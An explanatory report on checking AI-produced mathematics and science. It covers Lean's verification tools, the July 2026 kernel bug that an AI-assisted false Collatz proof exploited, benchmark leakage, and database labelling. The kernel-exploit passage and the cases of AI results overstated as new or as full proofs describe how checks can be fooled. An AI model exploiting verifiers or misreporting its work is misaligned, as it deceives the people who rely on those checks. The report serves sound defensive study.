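### Placeholders and separate specifications

Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which is convenient for work in progress. Files containing it still compile, with a warning, so a successful build doesn't guarantee a finished proof. A file can also declare the theorem itself as an axiom. The `#print axioms` command, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on, normally reveals both.

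A file written to deceive could do worse, because Lean code can run programs while Lean processes it. In May 2025, Rute (2025) asked Lean's developers for an official checker that would send exported proofs to a trusted kernel and track their axioms. Volunteers had already built two tools, SafeVerify and Rob Lewis's automatic grader, but Rute worried that they might rely on faulty components.

The Lean project's own tool is called Comparator. A person writes a "challenge" file with the definitions and the statement, using `sorry` where the proof should go. The AI model supplies a separate "solution" file. Comparator then checks that the solution proves the same statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. According to the Lean project's instructions, users can also have it run a second kernel, nanoda. OpenAI's August release contains the word `sorry`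 because it includes the challenge files.

Comparator works best when somebody other than the prover writes the challenge. In Lean Eval, Lean's benchmark for AI provers, contributors write the problem statements, and a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the answer. If the same model writes both files, Comparator can confirm only that they agree. For example, OpenAI's challenge file for Lech's conjecture states the corollary. A proof of the corollary would pass, and a reader could not tell from the result that the full conjecture is missing.

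### The kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the official kernel. It contained no placeholders, and both that kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

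Lean's creator explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean users can define a type of object by listing the ways to build one. A tree, for instance, is a node with a list of smaller trees attached. Lean calls this a nested type because trees appear inside another type, the list. The kernel translates nested types into a simpler form before checking them. If the definition included a parameter that none of its parts used, the parameter disappeared during the translation and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression in that parameter and derive a contradiction.

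A contradiction implies every statement, so the bug allowed a proof of anything. Lean (2026) warned in the release notes for the fix that the exploit worked even against Comparator. The bug did not affect proofs written in the ordinary way, because Lean's front end catches the invalid expression. An attacker had to write a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did not have this bug but failed to check something else. Kumar's proof placed the invalid expression where the old version of nanoda would accept it. A user had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, a week before the report on Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

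Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a short contradiction and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released a corrected version the same day. They later added tests for the exploit and a stricter check on nested types. They also found and fixed several other kernel bugs with help from a cybersecurity model at OpenAI.

Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug just before the Collatz case, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes, the bug did not affect Comparator. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) attributes the sudden run of discoveries to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs, but has not seen a model attack the kernel unless someone asked it to.

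A second kernel is a useful safeguard, but two kernels can still fail on the same proof. At the end of July, Paulson (2026), a developer of proof assistants, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that no independent checker seemed ever to have caught an error that a kernel had missed. Paulson also argued that Lean puts too much into its kernel. Nanoda has since rejected the exploits for all the bugs found with OpenAI's model, but Lean's developers later found a false proof that both kernels accepted.

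A stronger defence is a kernel with its own proof of correctness. Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote con-leche, a kernel for Lean, along with a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Con-leche therefore can't accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent or the compiler introduces an error. To guard against compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm.

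The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so the argument is slightly circular. This would matter only if an error in the official kernel affected that particular proof, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that runs all the kernels now included with Lean. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The largest AI-written project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current method of using outside kernels can't handle code of that size.

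### The falling cost of formalisation

Formalising a proof used to take so much work that mathematicians usually reserved it for exceptional theorems. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, compares a historical estimate of 40 hours per textbook page with the 17 hours that OpenAI's system took to formalise its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, and concludes that formal proof has become about 10,000 times cheaper. The comparison is doubtful, because the 40 hours are human labour on one page and the 17 hours are elapsed time for an AI system working on a whole proof.

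Formalisation times are easier to compare when the theorem is the same. Anthropic needed 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. By November 9, according to Quanta Magazine, the company's researchers could do it in 30 hours. That is about nine times faster.

The quality of formalisations has improved too. In May 2026, Meta announced formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors. By November, independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's work on the classification of finite simple groups and three other large bodies of mathematics. While formalising the classification, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Also in November, Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, which is over 500 pages long, was formally verified.

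Ordinary mathematicians can now check their own papers in this way. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that formalising a paper with AI was still difficult in February 2026 and produced very poor code. But within a month, Taylor and a collaborator had put two of their joint papers into Lean. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same. Taylor had attended about 10 hours of Lean classes, which was enough to check that the statements were right.

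People still need time to read the statements, and a faster model doesn't shorten that time. Google DeepMind has used AI to formalise thousands of research papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. The notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* says that the kernel has checked the proofs but that people still need to verify whether the statements match the papers.

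### The dispute over formalising everything quickly

Some AI enthusiasts want to formalise all of mathematics now. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) share the long-term goal but think rushing would do lasting damage.

Avigad and colleagues argue that formal code has little value if nobody uses it, and fear that a flood of unusable code would waste millions of dollars and discourage better work. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which another team was already working on. That other team tried to tidy up the AI's code for the 8-dimensional result, then decided it would be easier to throw it away and start again, still with help from AI. Buzzard likewise plans to continue a separate formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, despite Anthropic's success.

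These examples involve theorems that nobody seriously doubted, so checking them again added little. A new machine-written theorem is different, because mathematicians don't yet know whether it is true. Avigad and colleagues accept this for Navier–Stokes, where the written proof is mostly incomprehensible but the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct. Even ugly code that nobody will reuse seems worth having for checking bulk output.

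They also say that many manuscripts in OpenAI's October release differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways, and this complaint is harder to answer. Hasty formalisation makes the problem worse, because readers may trust a manuscript based on Lean code that proves a different statement.

Taylor decides how much of a formalisation to leave to AI according to its purpose. To check quickly whether a theorem is correct, Taylor lets a model write the Lean code with little human input, but to explore the overall structure of a proof or a field, Taylor guides the definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model. Taylor still thinks that human-led formalisation to Mathlib's standard perhaps gives the deepest understanding, because the mathematician has to find the best way to state and prove each result.

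### Novelty, importance and understanding

Lean can't determine whether a theorem is new. As mvidmar points out about the August results, the kernel verified every logical step but could not check whether someone else had already written the arguments. OpenAI's description of those problems needed correcting even though the proofs were sound.

The kernel also does not assess a theorem's importance, and checks a proof that 6 is even the same way it would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release appears to solve 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models compiled that ranking. Mathematicians may judge the problems differently, particularly once they see which results lead to further work.

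A proof can also pass checking without showing people why the theorem is true. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its October results. Formalisation can sometimes help people understand a proof. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, had small doubts about one of his proofs, so Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean's developers, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Scholze compared the proof to a thick jungle and called Lean an assistant in finding a way through.

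## Leaked data and circular validation

Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof even if an AI model copied it from a textbook, but accuracy scores are easier to distort. Researchers test a model on items with known answers to estimate its accuracy on the many items nobody has checked. That estimate will be too high if information about the test answers was used to build the model.

### Four ways to inflate a score

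In data leakage, information about the test items reaches the model while its developers are training it or choosing between versions. In circular validation, the predictions, or the data behind them, have helped to determine the "correct" answers. Between them, these problems can arise in four ways:

- The same item is in the training data and the test set, so the model can repeat a stored answer.
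- The test set contains close relatives of training items, such as another variant of the same gene or the same crystal with one element swapped.
- The labels come partly from the predictor or from information that it also uses.
- The developers pick whichever version of the model does best on the test set.

Picking the version of a program that does best on a test set can inflate the reported score even if nobody trained on that set. Suppose a team has 20 versions, each right 80% of the time, and tests them on 400 items. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of them will typically score almost 84%. Real versions tend to make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

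Close relatives can distort a test much more. Suppose geneticists have classified 20 variants in each of 100 genes. In half the genes, 18 variants are harmful and 2 are harmless, and in the other half the numbers are reversed. A useless program ignores the variant and gives the most common label among that gene's training variants. The table compares it with a program that can assess variants and is right 80% of the time in any gene.

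| Test set | Useless program | Useful program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random fifth of all the variants | 90% | 80% |
| Equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants from each gene | 50% | 80% |
| Genes missing from the training data | 50% | 80% |

A developer who used only the random split would choose the useless program.

### Circularity in tests of variant predictors

Geneticists use the word "circularity" for leakage too. Grimm and colleagues defined two types in 2015, as *In Silico Deciphering of the Potential Impact of Variants of Uncertain Significance* recounts. Type 1 circularity occurs when researchers test a predictor on its training variants. Type 2 occurs when the test variants are new but come from the same genes as the training variants, as in the example above. Livesey and Marsh extend both definitions to related genes, since a variant at the matching position in a related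 gene can reveal nearly as much about the test variant.

Type 1 circularity can change which predictor appears to be best. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms*, all seven machine-learning predictors examined did notably better on data with this circularity than on a set free of it, and they ranked differently on the two.

Researchers look for type 2 circularity by comparing "pure" genes, whose classified variants all have the same label, with "mixed" genes, whose variants include both labels. A predictor that has mainly learned which genes are harmful should do better on the pure ones. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* ran this test using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. FATHMM, an older predictor, scored 0.327 on pure genes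 and 0.183 on mixed ones. The gap may reflect type 2 circularity, but the two sets came from different databases and may differ in other ways.

The result can also be ambiguous. *Predicting deleterious missense genetic variants via integrative supervised nonnegative matrix tri-factorization* found that its method's sensitivity was lower on pure genes and concluded that the method was unaffected. But the specificity of one version rose from 0.67 to 0.90, as would be expected if the program had learned which genes usually have harmless variants.

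### Labels that depend on the predictor

Clinical laboratories count computer predictions as evidence when they classify variants for ClinVar, so some ClinVar labels depend on those predictions. If a predictor influenced the test labels, removing its training variants from the test set doesn't make the test independent.

Suppose 100 harmful variants each have 5 points of evidence from other sources, one short of "likely pathogenic". A predictor adds a point for 70 of them and nothing for the other 30. The 70 enter ClinVar as likely pathogenic. The 30 it missed remain uncertain, so researchers leave them out of test sets. When someone later tests the predictor on the labelled variants, its measured sensitivity is 100%, although its true sensitivity is 70%.

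*Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, a report on a CAGI challenge, points out that circularity may affect recent labels more than old ones, because laboratories can now give predictions more weight. The assessors excluded variants that were already listed in three major databases before the challenge closed. That protects against predictors having stored the answers, but it leaves the newest labels, which are the most likely to depend on predictions.

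Allele frequency (how common a variant is in the population) can cause the same problem. Under the clinical rules, a frequency above 5% is enough by itself to call a variant benign. A program that takes frequency as an input can reproduce this rule and score well without assessing damage to the protein. According to Livesey and Marsh, such predictors in the CAGI challenge did much worse on rarer variants, the ones doctors find hard to classify.

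Several designs avoid one or more of these problems. Researchers can measure how well a predictor ranks harmful variants above harmless ones within each gene. The useless program in the example gives every variant in a gene the same label, so it would do no better than chance on this measure. Researchers can also use equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants from each gene, but this discards a lot of data, reducing the CAGI test set from 10,456 variants to 2,140.

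Livesey and Marsh recommend using variants found in the general population, most of which are very rare, as the harmless group instead of variants that laboratories have labelled benign. A few of the population variants will be unrecognised harmful ones, especially in genes for recessive diseases. Researchers can also test predictors on laboratory assays, or choose one of the 38 predictors in the Livesey and Marsh benchmark that use no human variant data.

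A predictor trained on clinical labels can still be evaluated soundly. VARITY's developers took great care to limit circularity, and its clinical results were similar to those of predictors that used no human data.

### Ligand poses unlike those in the training data

Structural biologists usually train a model on structures released before a cut-off date and test it on later ones. For AlphaFold 3 and several similar models, the cut-off is 30 September 2021. These "co-folding" models predict the structure of a protein together with the ligand bound to it, including the ligand's pose (its position and shape).

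A date split keeps the exact test structures out of the training data, but laboratories often later solve the same protein with a slightly different ligand. To measure how much this matters, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the cut-off with the training data. Its similarity score, from 0 to 100, multiplies how much the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features by how much of the binding pocket the two proteins share. A 70% ligand overlap in a pocket that is 80% shared gives a score of 56.

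The *Runs N' Poses* benchmark tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its contacts with the protein were accurate. All four models did worse as similarity to the training data fell. About 75% of the ligands had similarity scores above 50, so the average over the whole set mostly reflects familiar poses. In a version of the benchmark that leaves out very common ligands, described on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page, only 76 of 2,073 complexes are in the least familiar band (0 to 20). Failing on all of them would lower a model's overall success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

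*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) gives success rates for 90 ligands in that band. Each model made 25 predictions per ligand.

| Model | Most confident prediction | Average of all 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 18.0% |

With only 90 ligands, AlphaFold 3's true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 39%. Choosing the most confident prediction hardly helped, and for two of the models it did slightly worse than picking at random.

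Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder by giving a physics-based docking program the true shape of each protein and the location of its pocket. The program did about as well on unfamiliar complexes as on familiar ones, so the difficulty seems to lie with the co-folding models. In another test, they copied the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and made only small adjustments. For the most familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy, particularly when they judged only the ligand's position. They needed the experimental structure to find the best complex to copy, so the method can't be used in practice, but it shows how accurate copying can be.

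More training data didn't obviously solve the problem. Boltz-2 was trained on structures released up to June 2023, over 25,000 more database entries than Boltz-1. More of the test complexes therefore resembled something in the training data, but Boltz-2 was no better than Boltz-1 on those that didn't.

Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models "largely memorize" ligand poses. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) points out that the team calculated similarity to the training data only once for each complex, using the experimental pose, not the models' predicted poses. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that accuracy depends on this similarity, but weaker evidence that a wrong prediction copies a training pose.

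Sequence similarity is probably a poor measure of whether a pose is familiar, which would explain an apparently contrary result. *SigmaDock* (2025) notes that AlphaFold 3's reported accuracy on PoseBusters, an older benchmark, falls as the protein's sequence becomes more similar to those in training. By the measure of Škrinjar and colleagues, 87% of the PoseBusters complexes score above 50. They also found familiar poses among complexes that pass the usual similarity filters, which require less than 40% sequence identity or less than 85% similarity between the ligands' chemical fingerprints.

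The right similarity measure also depends on the task. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined predictions of how tightly ligands bind to proteins. Accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was in the training data, but the ligand's similarity to known ligands made no significant difference. A test that paired new ligands with proteins from the training data would have missed the leak.

A chemist with a new complex can't calculate the pose similarity, because it requires the experimental structure. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a model's 25 predictions agree with each other. Across seven models, a correct top prediction had a higher agreement score than an incorrect one 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the confidence score ipTM. Agreement also distinguished correct from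 incorrect predictions better than similarity to the training data did. But a model can give the same wrong answer 25 times, so agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct.

### Random splits and weak matching in crystal databases

Crystal databases contain many closely related compounds, because chemists and search programs often start with a known structure and replace one element with a similar one. If researchers split such a database at random, the calcium and barium versions of a compound may end up in the training data and the strontium version in the test set. Strontium is between the other two in size, so a network can get the answer nearly right by interpolating. In a search for new materials, the network will often have to make predictions for combinations of elements that have no such neighbours in the training data.

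Suppose a network's average error is 20 meV per atom for familiar families of compounds and 100 meV per atom for unfamiliar ones. If 95% of a random test set is familiar, the measured error will be 24 meV per atom. In a search where half the candidates are unfamiliar, the error will be 60 meV per atom. Real differences can be this large. In tests by Szymanski and Bartel, CHGNet's error was about three times as large on crystals from two generative models as on those made by swapping elements in known compounds.

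A stricter split holds out every compound that contains a particular element or has a particular structure type. The Matbench Discovery test set only partly prevents leakage, because many of its element-swapped crystals still have relatives in the training data.

Researchers also need a program that recognises when two crystals are the same, so that they can remove duplicates from the test set and decide whether a predicted crystal is new. If the program misses a match, a model can get credit for predicting a crystal accurately and for discovering it, even though the crystal was in its training data.

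A novelty check can easily miss a match between a predicted crystal and a known one when either is disordered or their proportions of elements differ. MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide passed a novelty check even though its disordered relative was in the reference data, and the A-Lab had to withdraw a compound that was in its training data. However, a looser comparison may wrongly reject new crystals.

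### "Open" problems with published solutions

Mathematics had a public case of leakage in October 2025. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found papers with solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and "open" on his website meant only that he hadn't seen a solution.

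The search itself was useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) correctly lists the ten as already published, along with partial progress on ten other problems. It also says that mathematicians had wasted considerable effort on Erdős problems that turned out to have known answers.

Two months later, the student Kevin Barreto posted what seemed to be the first solution to an Erdős problem found by a language model by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Barreto apologised and asked the website's users to search the literature more carefully.

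The most informative audit concerns the 700 conjectures that Google DeepMind gave to a Gemini-based agent in December 2025. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to the answers:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the agent's own checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
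| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 |

Of the nine correct answers that weren't new, the agent had found five in the literature. It had worked out the other four itself, but people later found earlier solutions to those four problems. One of these solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

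The number of new solutions was once nine. It fell as the team searched further, consulted outside experts and published the results, always because earlier solutions turned up in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. The survey *From Solvers to Research* gives five, apparently from an earlier version. Feng and colleagues found searching the literature harder than checking the proofs. They also read the agent's reasoning logs for signs of copying, but logs can't show whether a solution was in the training data, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

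### Checks on novelty since 2025

When an AI model produces a proof, people now often search the literature separately for an earlier one. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, a forum user known for finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) says only that nobody has found earlier work, since a search can't prove that none exists. The community's wiki of AI contributions has a separate category for solutions where people later found comparable literature.

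Benchmark designers have become more careful too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, re-audited its list and removed a group theory problem whose answer was already in the literature. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Mathematicians had studied most of them heavily for decades, so an overlooked solution is less likely than for an obscure problem. By late October, people or AI models had solved 17 of them, but Epoch AI (2026) reports that the training data of every model tested so far ended before the first solution appeared.

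The First Proof project uses problems that its contributors have solved but never published. This guarantees that a solution exists and makes it very unlikely that a model has had access to it. The project's referees also assess novelty and citations.

Leakage can't invalidate a proof, because whether each step follows doesn't depend on what the model saw in training. It can undermine the claims that the result is new and that the model could solve similar problems without help. Similarly, if a chemist makes a crystal and confirms its structure, the crystal exists even if the model found it in a database.

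Novelty is also a matter of degree. A model may combine published ideas in a new way, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that experts can take time to tell a significant idea from repackaged work. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* says an OpenAI manuscript presented as its first innovation a step that had appeared prominently in a 2016 paper. The manuscript's theorem may still be new.

### What each remedy rules out

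| Remedy | What it rules out | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split by date | Stored copies of the test answers | Older relatives of the test items, and labels based on predictions |
| Split by similarity | Relatives that the chosen measure detects | Relatives that it doesn't detect |
| Equal labels within each gene | Credit for knowing which genes are usually harmful | Individual variants used in training |
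| Fresh experiments | Stored answers, labels based on predictions, and tuning to the test set | Relatives in the training data |
| Literature search | Earlier results that the searchers find | Results that they overlook or don't recognise |

A date split works only if the cut-off applies to everything that went into the model. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* tested the predictor REVEL on ClinVar variants released after its training data ended in October 2015. But REVEL also uses other predictors' scores as inputs, so a tester would have to check their training dates too. The new variants may also come from genes already in the training data, in which case the date split does not remove type 2 circularity.

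Combining splits protects better against leakage but can leave very little test data. Unfamiliar complexes are also becoming rarer, because each structure added to the Protein Data Bank makes later ones more likely to resemble something already in it.

Fresh experiments guard against the most routes for leakage but take the most work. They don't always make a model look worse. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* recounts that AlphaFold 2's structures had seemed worse than experimental ones for predicting ligand poses in tests on known complexes. But when researchers searched for new ligands using each kind of structure, they found similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality.

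## Keeping predicted and experimental entries apart in databases

Researchers can test a model against new measurements only if they can tell those measurements apart from the predictions stored beside them. Many people find both on the same websites. The Materials Project, for example, had characterised more than 200,000 real and hypothetical materials and registered over 600,000 users by 2025 (Berkeley Lab, 2025).

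A chemist who finds a crystal in a database that mixes predicted and experimental entries may assume that somebody has made it, or may announce a discovery because the crystal is wrongly labeled as never made. Developers also train new models on these records, so a wrong label can affect predictions made long afterward. Training on predictions can be reasonable when developers know which entries are predictions, as DeepMind did when it deliberately included predicted structures in AlphaFold 3's training data.

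### Protein models after 2006

For decades, the Protein Data Bank (PDB) accepted theoretical models as well as experimental structures. On July 1, 2002, its staff moved the theoretical files out of the main archive, according to RCSB PDB, the archive's American partner. They also left them out of the PDB's statistics, but researchers could still submit new models.

In November 2005, experimentalists and modellers met at Rutgers University to agree on a policy for archiving structural models. *Outcome of a Workshop on Archiving Structural Models of Biological Macromolecules* (Berman, Burley and colleagues, 2006) reports that computed models based on related proteins already far outnumbered experimental structures. The participants agreed unanimously that the Protein Data Bank (PDB) should hold only structures "substantially" based on measurements of real specimens. The wwPDB, the international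 partnership that runs the archive, applied the rule from October 15, 2006 (wwPDB, 2006).

The word "substantially" matters because every experimental structure is partly a model. The workshop wanted the PDB to keep accepting structures that researchers build by fitting known or modelled parts into a density map from electron microscopy. Crystallographers now often start from an AlphaFold prediction and adjust it to their X-ray data. The resulting structure belongs in the PDB under the 2006 rule, but a loop that the data barely constrain may stay close to the prediction.

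The workshop also called for a separate public archive of models, with a permanent identifier and an accuracy estimate for each. Participants could not agree on how to estimate accuracy. ModelArchive, based in Basel, now fills this role. Tauriello, Waterhouse and colleagues (2025) report in *ModelArchive* that it holds more than 600,000 models. These include about 1,300 that researchers originally deposited in the PDB between 1978 and 2006, according to Proteopedia. AlphaFold's predictions are in a separate, much larger database.

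Predictions have since returned to the PDB's American website, but not to the archive itself. According to RCSB PDB's *Computed Structure Models and RCSB.org*, the site includes about a million AlphaFold models and several sets from ModelArchive. Searches return only experimental structures unless the user turns on a switch. A dark blue flask icon marks experimental structures, and a cyan computer icon marks computed ones. Their identifiers also differ, and those of AlphaFold models start with "AF". Computed models come with pLDDT scores, which viewers usually show as colours from dark blue (above 90) to orange (below 50).

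The site lists each model as an "assembly" so that certain searches can find it. This could still mislead users, because the models don't describe how several chains fit together. For a protein that works as a pair, the listed assembly may be a single chain.

### What the "theoretical" flag means

The Materials Project can't separate its entries as cleanly, because it calculates nearly all its data itself, even for well-known minerals. In November 2019 it introduced a flag called "theoretical", which it sets to True if a crystal matches no experimental structure in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD).

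According to an answer on the project's forum, *Experimental vs Computational Data*, False means only that the structure is the same, within certain tolerances, as one obtained by experiment. The other properties on the page are usually still calculated. One is the band gap, which helps determine whether a material conducts electricity. Someone who downloads band gaps for all the crystals flagged False will therefore get calculated values, and the project warns that its standard method systematically underestimates band gaps.

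True is just as easy to misread. It means only that the project found no experimental match, and someone may still have made the crystal. The ICSD also contains some calculated structures, so an ICSD number doesn't prove that a crystal has been made. In *Conflicts between theoretical tag and icsd_ids tag*, Peking_jo asked about several crystals that had ICSD numbers but were flagged as theoretical. The numbers belonged to ICSD entries from papers on calculations, so the flag was probably right.

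In other cases it was wrong. In *Errors of determining if materials are experimentally observed*, robinzyb pointed out that the site listed the cubic form of gallium nitride as never observed, although many papers describe it and the entry had several ICSD matches. A member of the project's staff agreed that this looked like a bug.

Disorder probably caused more of these errors. When the project introduced the flag, it did not compare its crystals with disordered ICSD entries. Earlier that year it had added more than 47,000 materials, many of them ordered versions of disordered ICSD crystals. The ordered version of a compound that chemists had made could therefore be labeled theoretical.

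### What wrong labels do to discovery claims

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Most did not form as predicted, and ten had disordered structures related to the predicted ones. Three were new compounds with a predicted ordered structure.

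The team had relied mainly on the databases' records to exclude known compounds. A more thorough literature search later showed that three of the compounds they made were already known. One of them, YSnCu, is in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had flagged it as theoretical. Without the second search, the team could have announced six new compounds instead of three.

Wrong labels also affect models trained on them. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used the flag to train a model that estimates whether chemists can make a compound. They counted a composition as made if at least one of its structures was flagged False, which gave them 49,318 made compositions and 129,306 others.

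In testing, 76% of the compositions that the model picked were flagged as made. Some of the other 24% may be real compounds with the wrong flag rather than model errors, so Prein and colleagues consider the 76% conservative.

They made and measured 16 samples, nine of which contained the target or another crystal form of it. Three of the nine were almost identical to structures that the Materials Project already listed as made. Another three had similar structures in the ICSD, but the Materials Project had wrongly classed them as theoretical. The remaining three had no known structure in the ICSD, though a 2023 paper had already described the synthesis of one of them without providing a structure file.

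The opposite error is a false "experimental" label, which can lead a model trained on it to treat an impossible structure as real. Juelsholt found such a label on entry mp-21512, an oxide with two tantalum atoms for every chromium atom. As of March 2025, the Materials Project listed it as experimentally verified in the rutile structure, a common arrangement for metal oxides. But in experiments the rutile structure becomes distorted once tantalum makes up more than 65% of the metal atoms, and in this entry it makes up 67%.

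The same mistake appears in a Cambridge database that the Materials Project links to, but not in the ICSD. MatterGen, the model whose tantalum chromium oxide Juelsholt was investigating, was trained partly on data from the Materials Project. Nobody knows how common such errors are.

### How the Materials Project took in GNoME's crystals

The Materials Project has added GNoME's predictions in stages and recalculated them first.

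| Release | GNoME crystals |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Withdrew an earlier set of 2,047 |
| December 2024 | Added 15,483 |
| April 2025 | Added about 30,000 |
| April 2026 | Added 74,052, for a total of about 117,000 |

The project ran the new calculations with the newer r²SCAN functional. Its rules had required every material to have at least one calculation with the older type of functional, so it had to change them to include the first batch.

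Recalculating the energies can catch mistakes in the original values and may show that some crystals are less stable than GNoME's calculations suggested, but it can't reveal disorder.

DeepMind's licence for the GNoME data forbids commercial use, so users must accept it before they can see these entries. This requirement also keeps the predictions somewhat apart from the rest of the database, though that isn't its purpose. Most of the project's other hypothetical crystals can be viewed without accepting such a licence and are distinguished mainly by the flag.

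### Four policies on calculated crystals

The main crystal databases treat calculated structures quite differently.

| Database | Calculated structures | Repeated structures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICSD | Accepts selected ones as a separate class | Removes duplicates |
| Cambridge Structural Database (CSD) | Holds only experimental structures | Keeps every published determination and groups them by compound |
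| Crystallography Open Database (COD) | Leaves them to a sister database for theoretical structures | Keeps structures published more than once |
| Materials Project | Calculates almost all entries and flags those without an experimental match | Groups calculations of the same structure under one entry |

FIZ Karlsruhe, the German institute that runs the ICSD, has tagged theoretical entries since 2016. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) illustrates why a tag works better than guessing from the text. The study used 167,500 ICSD entries from before 2016, none of which should be theoretical under the institute's policy. A search for calculation-related words still flagged some of them, because experimental papers often mention DFT. For newer versions of the ICSD, the study recommends an internal tag that records how each structure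 was created.

The ICSD's approach is convenient for careful users, who can search predicted and experimental entries in one place, but every project that copies the data has to copy the tag too. The CSD's approach is safer for people who download the whole database without reading the manual.

### The dispute over duplicate crystals

Even if every label is correct, a database can contain the same structure more than once. In December 2025, a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News* suggested that duplicates were "flooding" crystal databases. It drew on work by Vitaliy Kurlin of the University of Liverpool, who has long argued that crystallographers use an unreliable method to compare structures.

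A crystal file normally describes a small repeating box, called the unit cell, and the positions of the atoms in it. Kurlin points out in *Duplicate dilemma* that infinitely many boxes can describe the same crystal, and that a tiny movement of the atoms can suddenly change the size of the smallest box.

For example, in a row of identical atoms 3 Å apart, the smallest repeating unit is 3 Å long and contains one atom. If every other atom moves 0.005 Å to the right, the smallest unit becomes 6 Å long and contains two atoms. A program that compares only the repeating units could easily treat the two rows as unrelated.

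Kurlin and colleagues compare distances instead. For each atom in the unit, their program lists the distances to its nearest neighbours in increasing order. It gives each list a weight equal to the share of atoms that have it. Here every atom in a row has the same list:

| Row | Distances to the four nearest atoms (Å) |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 3, 3, 6, 6 |
| Shifted | 2.995, 3.005, 6, 6 |

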